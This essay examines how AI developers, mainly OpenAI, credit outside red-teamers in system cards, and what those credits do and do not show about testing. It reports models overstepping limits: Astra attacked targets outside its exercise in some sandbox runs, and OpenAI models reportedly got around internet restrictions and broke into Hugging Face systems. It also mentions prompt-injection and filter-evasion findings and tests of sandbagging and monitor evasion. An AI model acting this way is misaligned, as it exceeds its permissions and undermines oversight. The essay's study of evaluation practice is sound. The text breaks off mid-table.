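# How AI system cards credit outside red-teamers, and what those credits reveal

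## System cards and the outsiders who test models before release

A system card is a document in which an AI developer reports how it tested a model, which risks it knows of and which safeguards it has added, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering out harmful output. Some developers call it a model card. The developer writes the card itself and normally publishes it on or near the day the model is released. In many cards, the developer also credits outside testers, meaning people or organizations it does not employ. These credits range from a name in a list of thanks to several paragraphs of results.

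How much a reader can infer from a well-known institute's name in a system card depends largely on how the outside testing worked and how much of it the developer published. A reader may assume that the institute had enough access and time to examine the whole model, that the developer fixed the problems it found, and that the institute was free to say whatever it liked, but the name alone doesn't establish any of this.

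### From model card to system card

The format comes from research on fairness. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a short record of how well it performs and for whom. The nine researchers, most of them at Google, presented it at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. One case they had in mind was that of Joy Buolamwini. When she was a graduate student, commercial recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and others later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, but by then the systems were already in use.

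Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card of one or two pages with nine headings, and with test results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. They wrote two examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. The developer gives its name under the first heading, partly so that readers can spot potential conflicts of interest. No heading covers who ran the tests. Mitchell and colleagues seem to have assumed that the developer would run them, which was reasonable for a smile detector tested on a set of labelled photographs.

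Model cards became common enough that a statistical study, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), could draw on 32,000 of them. A system card has the same purpose but covers more. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used the term since 2022. A white paper by its staff, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), defines a model as the trained algorithm and a system as one or more models together with the software, interfaces and other components around them. An output filter, for example, is part of the system. The opening lines of OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), for an image generator, list its contents as red-teaming by external experts, evaluations of key risks, and measures to reduce them.

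Cards have also grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the company's flagship model, has more than fifty figures. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026, the day it announced the model's release, and revised it on three later dates that month. One revision corrected scores from a misconfigured health test, and others added appendices on further products, so two people who cite the card may have read different texts. OpenAI describes the card's account of safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that might help attackers. The company's leadership relied on the internal report when judging the safeguards sufficient for release.

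### Red-teaming and evaluation

Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The tester writes requests, checks the responses and follows up on any that suggest a weakness. In an evaluation, the designers instead fix the tasks and scoring rule in advance, so that anyone who runs it on two models can compare the results.

Ahmad and colleagues give an example of red-teaming from DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. Testers found a class of substitute descriptions that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system. An example of an evaluation comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which describes work by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided. METR ran an agent built on GPT‑4o through 77 tasks, mainly in software engineering,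 machine learning and cybersecurity, and compared its performance with that of people working under time limits.

Red-teamers provide examples, which show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Evaluations measure how often a model fails, but only in the ways their designers thought to test. OpenAI cautions that the UK AI Security Institute's alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra covered "a small band of undesired behaviors" and may have missed others.

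Developers turn red-teamers' findings into automated tests. Red-teamers working on DALL·E 3 found gaps in how it handled misleading images and pictures of self-harm, among other things. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI took the testers' requests in some of these areas and had GPT-4 write many more like them. An automatic classifier then checked whether the component that passes requests to the image generator refused the bad ones or rewrote them sufficiently. OpenAI could easily repeat that check on later versions. A score in a system card may therefore draw on the work of outsiders who did not run the test themselves.

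Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside red-teamers are most useful when a model does something new, because nobody yet has a reliable benchmark for it. They also hope independent experts will strengthen trust in the results "by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest".

### Four kinds of outside tester

The outsiders in OpenAI's cards fall into four kinds, based on whom they work for. The oldest arrangement is to invite individual experts. In February 2022, before releasing DALL·E 2, OpenAI asked 23 external researchers to look for flaws in it, according to a press report archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI. Individual experts may know more than the developer's staff about subjects such as chemistry, child safety or the politics of a particular region.

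Commercial red-teaming firms, which sell testing as a service, can also run evaluations. Gray Swan, which develops automated tools for attacking AI systems, evaluated GPT-6 Astra using 1,810 attacks from its own collection. All were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read while doing a task for someone else. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5 per cent when the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, compared with 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

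SecureBio is a non-profit evaluator that studies catastrophic biological risks. It ran its own tests of biological knowledge, longer laboratory-style computing tasks and refusals on several versions of Astra. It also supplied 322 virology questions that OpenAI used in its own testing. A system card may therefore name an outside group because the group tested the model, or only because the developer used the group's test.

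Government institutes make up the fourth kind. The UK AI Security Institute built a new evaluation for Astra after other models had attacked real open-source software projects. It placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, though no real system was within reach, and watched whether the model would go after targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

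Ahmad and colleagues also mention university groups and public contests with prizes. The categories overlap, since a firm and a government institute may both run evaluations, and an expert may work alone on one model and for an organisation on the next.

### One test from start to finish

The GPT‑4o system card of August 2024 contains enough detail to trace most of the history of one finding. GPT‑4o takes in and produces speech directly, using a single neural network for text, images and sound. This created risks that earlier text models did not have.

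Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's staff first work out what they do not yet know about the model and who might misuse it, then look for people to match. For GPT‑4o, the company worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. Red-teamers and the company would normally agree on pay and confidentiality, but OpenAI's account of the red-teaming gives no such terms. Ahmad and colleagues only recommend fair compensation, informed consent and mental health support, because the work involves thinking like an attacker and handling harmful material.

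The testers then received access to checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development and may differ from the version the developer releases. OpenAI published one measure of this difference for GPT‑4o. On tests where the model should refuse to identify a speaker by voice, an early version refused 83 per cent of the time and the deployed version 98 per cent. What testers may see of a checkpoint, and for how long, also varies.

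Testing ran in four phases from early March to late June 2024. Ten people tested early checkpoints in the first phase, and 30 tested checkpoints with early safeguards in the second. The third and fourth phases had 65 people each, and those in the fourth tested candidates for the final version through the iPhone app's voice mode. The phases add up to 170 people, but the stated total is "more than 100", so some testers presumably took part in more than one phase. OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and attack safeguards that were still in development.

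During testing, the model occasionally began to imitate the user's voice. In a clip OpenAI published with the card, it shouts "No!" and continues the sentence in a voice like the red-teamer's. OpenAI wrote in the card only that it observed this "during testing". Three months later, Ahmad and colleagues credited the discovery to red-teaming, but not to any named person or phase.

A red-teamer's report to OpenAI usually contains the request, the model's output, the category of the problem, a risk rating and notes on how the tester chose that rating. OpenAI then checks whether an existing policy covers the example. If none does, it must decide whether to write a new policy or change the behaviour it wants from the model.

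To address the voice problem, OpenAI trained the model on examples that used only approved voices. It also built a classifier that checks the output as the model speaks and ends the conversation if the voice does not match the chosen one. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4 per cent of its alarms in English were false, and about 5 per cent in other languages. OpenAI acknowledges that the model could still deviate from the chosen voice, and it relied on the classifier to catch this.

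Red-teamers also got the model to speak false claims and conspiracy theories aloud, and worried that listeners would find them more persuasive than readers would. OpenAI listed this among the risks for which its countermeasures were "nascent or still in development", and pointed to its own persuasion study, in which it had rated the risk from speech as low.

OpenAI published its summary on 8 August 2024. By then the text version of GPT‑4o was already in public use, and outsiders were still red-teaming the version for software developers. The table shows what the card's account of the red-teaming includes about each step and what it leaves out.

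| Step | Visible to a reader of the card | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Number of testers, languages, countries, fields of expertise | Names; how OpenAI chose among candidates |
| Contract | Nothing | Pay, confidentiality, any right to publish |
| Access to a checkpoint | Four phases, with the kinds of input and output in each | Full differences between each checkpoint and the released model |
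| Testing | Risk areas and overall dates | Hours per tester; most of the requests they tried |
| Report to the developer | Selected findings and sound clips | The reports themselves; the testers' risk ratings |
| Fixes | Selected countermeasures, with OpenAI's scores | Findings that OpenAI did not publish; who decided what to fix |
| Developer's summary | The finished text | Whether any tester read or corrected a draft |
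| Release | Date of the card; which version was already public | Whether any tester advised delay |

The card gives METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, their own section on third-party assessments. OpenAI brought them in after it had released the text version, "to add an additional layer of validation". The card's account of the red-teaming gives only the number of people who had worked on checkpoints since March, not their names. A reader could mistake the two organizations' names for proof of testing before the text release, because only the opening clause of their section gives the timing.

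## How system cards have credited outside testers since 2022

OpenAI names the GPT‑4o red-teamers at the back of the system card, not in its account of the red-teaming. After several pages of staff credits, it thanks its "expert testers and red teamers" and lists 97 people, in roughly alphabetical order, and three organizations.

A developer can credit outside testers by listing individuals, listing organizations, giving an organization its own section in the body of the card, or publishing a number without names. It can also say nothing. OpenAI has done all of these, often several in the same card. It has used outside red-teamers since DALL·E 2 in 2022, and it says its GPT‑4o red-teaming built on earlier work for GPT‑4 and for GPT‑4V, the version of GPT‑4 that accepts images. The table compares four of its later cards.

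| OpenAI card | Date | Form of credit | Are roles stated? | Non-endorsement statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o | August 2024 | List of 97 people; list of three organizations; sections on two of those organizations | Only for the two organizations with sections | Yes |
| o1 | December 2024 | Three lists on a page for external testers; thanks without names on a page of staff credits | Only through the headings of the lists | Yes |
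| GPT‑5.5 | April 2026 | Seven sections on five named organizations; a count of early-access partners | Yes, for the named organizations | No heading for one |
| GPT‑6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Seven sections on five named organizations; four unnamed firms; several counts of experts | Yes | None in the main text |
| GPT‑6 Astra, appendix on "dots" | 29 September 2026 | Mention of external red-teamers, with no names or number | In general terms | None |

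The 2024 cards credit many individuals by name, while the 2026 cards mostly credit organizations. Four cards are too few to show when this changed, since OpenAI published others in between, including the GPT‑5 card. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI write their own cards and may credit testers differently.

### The GPT‑4o lists

The main GPT‑4o list contains only names, without employers, countries or fields. One person appears as "Alexa W". OpenAI does not match the names to the four phases of testing. A footnote in the body of the card lists 26 self-reported fields of expertise, including chemistry, law and child safety, but OpenAI does not identify which testers reported which fields.

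The list is also missing at least four people, unless OpenAI's stated total of more than 100 includes staff of the three organizations.

OpenAI lists the 97 outsiders under the single heading "Red Teamers", but its staff credits on the same pages are far more specific. OpenAI names one lead for audio safety and another for red-teaming, and has separate headings for the people who wrote the blog post, produced the demonstrations or worked on pricing.

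The three organizations are METR, Apollo Research and Virtue AI, an AI security company. Unlike the other two, Virtue AI has no section among the third-party assessments, so the list shows that it took part but not what it tested.

Ten more people appear below the organizations under "Uhura Evals", the name of an evaluation. They seem to be credited for helping to create a test rather than for attacking the model. OpenAI also thanks Microsoft's safety teams for "their partnership on safe deployment". Microsoft is an outside company but also OpenAI's business partner, and the wording doesn't show whether its safety teams tested GPT‑4o.

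### The non-endorsement statement

OpenAI states directly above the 97 names that taking part in the red-teaming "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAI's policies". It repeated this sentence word for word in its credits for o1. The thanks before it hardly changed, except that OpenAI now called the testers "expert adversarial testers".

The statement covers OpenAI's policies and its plans for releasing the model. It does not cover the card itself, so readers can't tell from it whether the testers thought OpenAI had described their findings fairly. It also doesn't show whether any of them opposed the release, so the list could include both testers who considered GPT‑4o ready and testers who considered it dangerous.

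Just before the non-endorsement statement, OpenAI writes that the testers "informed our risk assessments as well as the System Card output". It credits them as a group and does not attribute any finding to a particular person.

The statement presumably applies to METR and Apollo too, since they are in the list of "Red Teaming Organizations" below it, although the body of the card covers their work separately from the red-teaming.

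### The o1 lists

In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The introduction to the *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions external red-teaming alongside OpenAI's safety evaluations and its evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm.

OpenAI split the credits for o1 between two web pages. On the first, which is mainly for staff, OpenAI thanks the outside testers without naming them and gives the non-endorsement statement. It does name the three OpenAI people who worked on external red-teaming (Lama Ahmad, Michael Lampe and Troy Peterson) and four others who worked on internal red-teaming.

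The second page is for external testers and has three lists. Two, for red-teaming individuals and red-teaming organizations, follow the pattern of the GPT‑4o card. The third, headed "Preparedness Collaborators", has 17 people and is much harder to interpret.

Five of the 17 had already appeared in the GPT‑4o card in August 2024: Chan Jun Shern, Dane Sherburn, Giulio Starace, James Aung and Oliver Jaffe. OpenAI listed them there under "System Card Contributions", part of its statement of authorship, along with twelve people whom it later credited on the o1 staff page for "Preparedness Evaluations". For o1, OpenAI listed the five with the external testers.

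None of the 17 collaborators appears on the o1 staff page, which suggests that OpenAI distinguished between the two groups. The five may have been contractors, or their jobs may have changed between the two models. The GPT‑4o credits end by thanking "every OpenAI team member not explicitly mentioned above". This implies that the people named above were team members, but a company might also call contractors team members. The position of the five is unclear without their contracts or employment records.

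A count of o1's outside testers that added up all three lists would include at least five people who had recently contributed to one of OpenAI's own system cards. A more cautious count would use the lists of red-teaming individuals and organizations, and leave out the collaborators unless other evidence showed whom they worked for.

According to the version notes in the o1 system card, the credited external red-teamers tested a near-final checkpoint, while OpenAI ran its own safety evaluations on the version released on 5 December. Between the two, OpenAI improved how well the model followed instructions and formatting requests. The base model was the same, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied.

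### Sections on named organizations

By 2026, OpenAI was giving outside organizations their own sections in the body of its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has seven such sections, covering five organizations. Most of the headings begin with "External Evaluations for", followed by the subject and the organization's name, so the table of contents shows who tested what. The GPT‑6 Astra card, published a little over four months later, also has seven sections covering five organizations, but some of the organizations and subjects are different.

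| Organization | Subject in the GPT‑5.5 card | Subject in the GPT‑6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological capabilities | Biological capabilities; biological safeguards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Biological capabilities; cyber capabilities | No section |
| Irregular | Cyber capabilities | Cyber capabilities |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber capabilities; cyber safeguards | Alignment; monitorability |
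| Apollo Research | Sandbagging | Deception and sabotage |
| Gray Swan | No section | Prompt injection |

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Monitorability is how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The Astra card has no section on CAISI, a US government body. CAISI may not have tested this model, or OpenAI may have received results that it did not publish, so the omission does not show that CAISI had stopped testing OpenAI's models.

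A section can convey much more than an entry in a list. From the list, a reader learns only that Virtue AI red-teamed GPT‑4o. The Astra card has a section on Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. There, OpenAI names three sets of tests and gives results for each. In one set, which used real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

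The sections usually appear next to OpenAI's own tests of the same risk. In the GPT‑5.5 card, for example, the three outside evaluations of cyber capabilities follow four with no outside organization in their headings. This order makes it easier to see where outsiders and OpenAI tested the same kind of ability, though they may have used different tasks and model versions.

None of the sections in the Astra card is signed. OpenAI writes about the organizations in the third person, sometimes reporting a result as fact and sometimes attributing an opinion, as in "Apollo believes." It doesn't say whether the organizations wrote the sections or approved the wording.

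The sections do contain warnings from the testers about the limits of their results. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested abilities that might help Astra avoid monitoring, but OpenAI reports that the institute "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". This warning differs from the non-endorsement statement of 2024. It limits what readers can conclude from the institute's results and gives no opinion on whether OpenAI should have released Astra.

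The change also made individual testers less visible. In the Astra card, OpenAI does not name the staff who did the work at any of the five evaluators. The card has no acknowledgments list, and nothing like the list of 97 people who tested GPT‑4o. OpenAI might still thank people elsewhere, as it did for o1.

Some other organizations appear in the Astra card because they supplied material for tests. Gryphon Scientific helped OpenAI write 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and FutureHouse created questions about laboratory protocols that OpenAI adapted. Dyno Therapeutics developed a test in which the model predicts the behaviour of engineered viral shells, and Velocity Bio provided unpublished measurements of how mutations affect a protein. OpenAI does not report that any of the four tested Astra, so counting the companies named in the card would overstate the number of evaluators.

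### Numbers without names

OpenAI also gives numbers for groups of outsiders it does not name. The GPT‑5.5 card mentions feedback from "nearly 200 early-access partners". These partners reported on real uses of the model, which may have revealed safety problems, but the number is not a count of red-teamers.

The Astra card gives several counts of this kind. Twelve independent experts with doctorates answered troubleshooting questions so that OpenAI could compare the model's score with theirs. Another 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists attended a two-day workshop on the biological risks of future models. Four private red-teaming organizations looked for ways around Astra's safeguards.

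OpenAI surveyed 14 unnamed external experts when setting thresholds for three new tests of biological prediction, which help it decide whether a model has reached "Critical", the most dangerous level in its framework. Astra fell short of all three thresholds. On the first test, the threshold was 0.60 and Astra's best score was 0.40. On the second, the threshold was 0.75 and the best score was 0.45, from a version with refusals removed or reduced. On the third, where lower scores are better, the threshold was 9.40 and the best score was 12.58.

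OpenAI concluded from these tests and a fourth that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology. It describes the thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set. To set them, it drew on the 14 experts, internal discussions and, for the third test, a statistical baseline. Readers cannot find out what any of the experts specializes in, whether they agreed with one another, or whether they had other ties to the company.

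The appendix on dots has even less detail. Dots are agents built on Astra that keep working in the background for a user. OpenAI writes that internal and external teams tried to trick the agents into revealing private data or exceeding their instructions. It then reports the findings of "red-teamers" as a single group, without saying how many were external or which findings came from the external testers.

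OpenAI says it withholds its detailed scenarios for biological attacks because they might help someone carry one out, although it showed them to "select trusted third parties" for comment. That reason doesn't account for the reviewers' anonymity, and the card gives no reason for leaving out the names of the 14 experts or the four red-teaming organizations.

### Subjects with no outside credit

A card can credit outside testers on some subjects but not others. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do the research that produces better models. Both 2026 cards have sections for outside organizations on biological risks and cybersecurity but none on self-improvement, for which the GPT‑5.5 card lists four tests and the Astra card lists five.

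OpenAI decided that Astra was below its "High" threshold for self-improvement. Its published evidence comes from evaluations it ran itself, some on problems from its own research. In one, the model has to find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra scored 78 per cent. An outsider would need access to the company's internal code to repeat that test, but other tests in the group use public machine-learning competitions or openly available models. OpenAI does not say whether it asked anyone outside the company to check the results.

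## What developers, testers and critics say a credit is worth

Developers, testers and critics mostly agree that outsiders find problems a company's own staff would miss. They disagree about what readers can conclude when the company credits those outsiders in its system card. Developers present the credit as a sign of openness. Testers value it as recognition but don't consider it their endorsement of the model. Critics think it encourages trust without giving readers a way to check whether that trust is deserved.

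### The developers' case

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red-teaming at OpenAI: discovering new risks, attacking safeguards, adding specialist knowledge, and getting an assessment from people outside the company. As an example of specialist knowledge, they cite scientists who helped assess how well o1 could develop protocols for biology experiments.

The argument for using outside specialists is easy to accept, because a developer needs many kinds of expertise, each only briefly. In 2022 OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts to test GPT‑4. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, according to *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of them. One was Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, who got GPT‑4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. OpenAI used the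 group's findings to retrain the model before launch. The company could have employed a chemist, but it would also have needed a Kenyan lawyer, a Farsi speaker and a researcher on military uses of AI, each for a week or less.

Outsiders may also notice abilities that nobody had thought to test. According to Ahmad and colleagues, red-teamers found that GPT‑4 could encrypt and decrypt text. OpenAI's staff then built evaluations to test whether one model could disguise a message and another could recover it.

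None of this requires the company to publish anyone's name. Ahmad and colleagues list details that a developer "might choose to disclose", including the model versions, the subjects of testing, the testers' backgrounds and examples that influenced decisions, but they don't mention names.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes a clearer case for naming testers. It says that outside assessments "protect against blind spots" and against "self-confirmation", and claims that publishing them "builds trust by showing how external input shapes our capability evaluations and safeguards". OpenAI names several of the organizations and links to reports that METR and Irregular published on GPT‑5 and Apollo Research published on o1. A reader who sees METR's name in a card can therefore look for METR's own report and compare it with the developer's summary, which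 is probably the best reason to publish a name. However, OpenAI reviewed all three reports for confidentiality and accuracy before they came out.

OpenAI's most convincing example relies more on record-keeping than on names. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, it asked outsiders to review its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The GPT‑4o card lists 97 names but includes no comparable record.

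Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of red-teaming. Findings go out of date when the developer updates the model, and many smaller organizations can't afford the work. Red-teaming can harm the testers, and its findings could help criminals if they leaked. Testers also see a model early, which may give them an unfair advantage in research or business. As models become more capable, fewer people will know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

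OpenAI's own staff conclude that red-teaming needs thresholds set by people outside the company and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers. They therefore claim less for red-teaming than a reader might infer from a long list of credited testers.

### The testers' case

A credit can serve as a professional reference for a tester. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, publicised its senior fellow Heather Frase's role in testing GPT‑4, which suggests that it saw value in the connection.

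Most of the people Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour, or roughly $1,000 to $4,000 for 10 to 40 hours of work. For an established academic or lawyer, early access and recognition may well have been worth more than the money. This is only indirect evidence that credits help careers, but it suggests why people want them.

The testers were much less united about the model, though an acknowledgments list would thank them all equally. Many told Murgia that OpenAI had assessed safety rigorously. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the company had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. Roya Pakzad, who tested the model in English and Farsi, found stereotypes about marginalised communities even in later versions, and found that it invented more names and events in Farsi than in English. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for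 AI Safety, wanted "much more robust safety evaluations" before AI systems could act on the internet.

Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who tested GPT‑4, argued that the red-teaming was too narrow in an interview for Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023). He said traditional red-teaming mostly protects the system under test, whereas GPT‑4 could damage public institutions and trust. He proposed "violet teaming", in which people would also use the technology to build defences for those institutions.

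Nathan Labenz, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, gives a more detailed account of testing GPT‑4. Labenz, who co-founded the video company Waymark, received the model as a customer in August 2022 and then asked to join the red team. He says he worked 80 hours a week for two months without pay. He estimates that only about 30 people took part, that half of them were engaged, and that most had little skill at writing prompts. Murgia's figure of 50 may include people who joined later.

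Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch because the benefits would greatly outweigh the harms. He also told the company that it did not have the model "anywhere close to under control" and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release without progress on safety. Citing his name as evidence for or against the release would therefore leave out part of what he said.

He then took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. By his account, OpenAI removed him from the red team because he had been talking to people outside the company. He stayed silent for about a year, partly to avoid publicising criminal uses of the model and partly because he "worried about damaging [his] relationship with OpenAI". According to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he released his interview about these events on 22 November 2023, shortly after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive.

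This is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reason to object to a tester discussing an unreleased model. Labenz himself praised much of the company's later safety work. But if a tester might keep quiet for fear of losing a relationship with the developer, a credited tester's silence doesn't necessarily mean agreement.

A later group of testers complained more directly about the use of their names and reputations. In November 2024, artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, shared that access with the public in protest, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists after three hours. In *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues write that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", but that they came to believe it wanted them to advertise Sora as a useful tool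 for artists. They said they were not its "PR puppets" or "validation tokens", and objected to working unpaid and to needing OpenAI's approval before sharing each video.

The Sora letter is mainly about the treatment of artists and contains no evidence on the quality of OpenAI's safety testing. It does show that some testers think a company can gain more from their association with its product than from their findings.

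### The critics' case

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises covered DeepMind's Gopher, Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT‑4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at the hacker conference DEF CON. The five Carnegie Mellon researchers found no agreement on what red-teaming involves, who should do it or what developers should report afterwards.

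Some critics warn that using red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk is "security theater", meaning that it reassures people without making them much safer. They do not apply the phrase to red-teaming in general.

Feffer and colleagues' evidence is mostly about missing information. In three of the six cases, the public could see examples of the harmful output that testers had found, but a full set of attacks, 38,961 in all, was public in only one case. Developers usually disclosed costs, such as hourly pay, for crowdworkers but not for experts. Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a developer had dealt with the problems. They fear that red-teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a developer cites testing as an assurance without detailing what the testers found or what it fixed.

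Feffer and colleagues say little about lists of names, but their argument applies to such lists too. Naming a well-known expert or institute makes a card look more credible, yet the reader usually can't find out how much work that expert or institute did.

Ahmad and colleagues thank Michael Feffer and 15 other people for "helpful advice, feedback, and comments" on their paper. Feffer was the lead author of a critique published ten months earlier, which Ahmad and colleagues cite when they acknowledge that red-teaming is not enough on its own. Someone who read only the acknowledgments might take him for a supporter of OpenAI's approach.

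None of the six exercises ended with a decision to withhold the model. According to Feffer and colleagues, conflicting interests may keep a developer's own team from ever recommending that a model be withheld, while an outside team may recommend it but cannot enforce it.

The finding is weaker than it sounds, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching for public reports, and a developer has less reason to publish a report on a model it never releases. A release can also be reasonable if the developer has fixed what the testers found. The researchers acknowledge that companies may do more in private than they disclose, and that in every case red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their argument is therefore much stronger against how companies report red-teaming than against red-teaming itself.

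Later critics have looked for the same missing details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. One developer, which had written that "external experts" would supplement its internal security teams, scored 10 per cent for third-party checks on its safeguards because it had not described the process, the expertise required or the methods. The developer was describing its testing policy rather than crediting people for completed work, but "external experts" would be just as uninformative in a system card.

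*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that outside evaluations had become increasingly common, but there was still "little consensus" on their scope and methods or on how developers should disclose and act on the results. Feffer and colleagues had made much the same complaint more than two years earlier.

### Reasons for withholding names

A developer may have good reasons not to name its testers. Some testers will not want their names permanently and publicly linked to a company, or to testing that involves subjects such as child abuse and extremism. Several artists signed the Sora letter anonymously.

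People who test a model on hatred or politics could plausibly face harassment. Ahmad and colleagues discuss the psychological harm that the work itself can do to testers, especially those from marginalised groups, but they do not mention abuse from strangers who have seen a tester's name.

Security is usually a better reason to withhold findings than to withhold names. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) noted that OpenAI had published few specific examples of the model's answers about weapons. Sarah Shoker, an OpenAI researcher, explained that the company wanted to inform "good-faith readers without informing bad actors". OpenAI still credited Shoker by name for her work on national security red-teaming. Withholding a name might make sense if criminals could pressure the tester into revealing a dangerous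 method, but that would apply to few of the people on a typical list.

Commercial confidentiality affects many more testers. OpenAI warned applicants to its Red Teaming Network, a pool of paid experts, that projects often involve non-disclosure agreements or stay confidential "for an indefinite period". In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, even the terms of the agreement count as confidential. A tester bound by those terms might be unable to explain what it had agreed to, even after the developer had named the tester.

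Confidentiality can also make it hard to establish that any testing took place. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked developers whether they had commissioned independent tests before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, selected "yes", but wrote in its explanation that it intended to share its model with certain organizations and preferred, without giving a reason, "not to disclose their identities". The explanation describes a plan, not the completed tests that "yes" implies, and readers cannot ask the organizations which is correct because they are not named.

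The usual reply is that a developer can name an institution without naming its staff. OpenAI does this for the five evaluators with sections in the GPT‑6 Astra card. Employees keep some privacy, and readers can still question the organization or look for its own reports.

Naming an institution works only when the institution did the testing. If a professor tests a model privately, naming the university would wrongly suggest that the university took part. The developer could instead publish such testers' fields, how it chose them and whether they have other ties to the company. OpenAI could have done that for the 14 unnamed experts it surveyed when setting Astra's biological thresholds.

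### Scope, access, influence and independence

Most of the disagreement about credits is about four questions. One is which risks the testers examined and which they left out. Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI's staff generally choose the initial subjects, because they know the model best, and that outside experts then refine or broaden them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes current practice as "narrowly focused on technical vulnerabilities" in models. Ovadya made a similar complaint about GPT‑4. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, also raises the question of who should take part.

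Access is what the developer let the testers see and use, and for how long. Ahmad and colleagues think testers can effectively assess the risks of releasing a model or product without seeing its internal workings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that outsiders need more access than that to verify a company's results, and that continued access to the same model would help stop developers from publishing only their best runs.

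*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and recommends giving evaluators roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. The paper argues that testing a model from outside reveals little about dangers within the company. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's models got around internet restrictions during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

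Testers have influence if their findings change the model, its safeguards or the decision to release it. OpenAI points to findings that led to fixes. Critics want to know what happened to the other findings, and whether any result could have stopped a release. Labenz says that when he warned that GPT‑4 was not under control, OpenAI replied "thank you for the feedback". He could not tell from that reply whether anyone would act on the warning.

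Independence depends on how much control the developer has over the testers and what they publish. OpenAI describes its outside assessors as independent and says it never makes payment conditional on their results. But its published contract terms require testers to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shares its planned summaries with evaluators before release but has "the final say" over the content of system cards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises the further difficulty that evaluators often need privileged access, which only the developer can grant.

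## Whether a credit shows what was tested and found

OpenAI published a list of the people who took part in its 2024 GPT‑4o red-teaming programme and a fairly detailed outline of the work, but a reader can't tell which people did which parts of it.

### What a headcount covers

OpenAI gave testers a model with different inputs and outputs in each of four phases. The headline figures of more than 100 testers, 45 languages and 29 countries obscure this, because they suggest that a large group examined a single product.

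| Phase | Testers | Input | Output | Conversations | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | One exchange | Internal tool |
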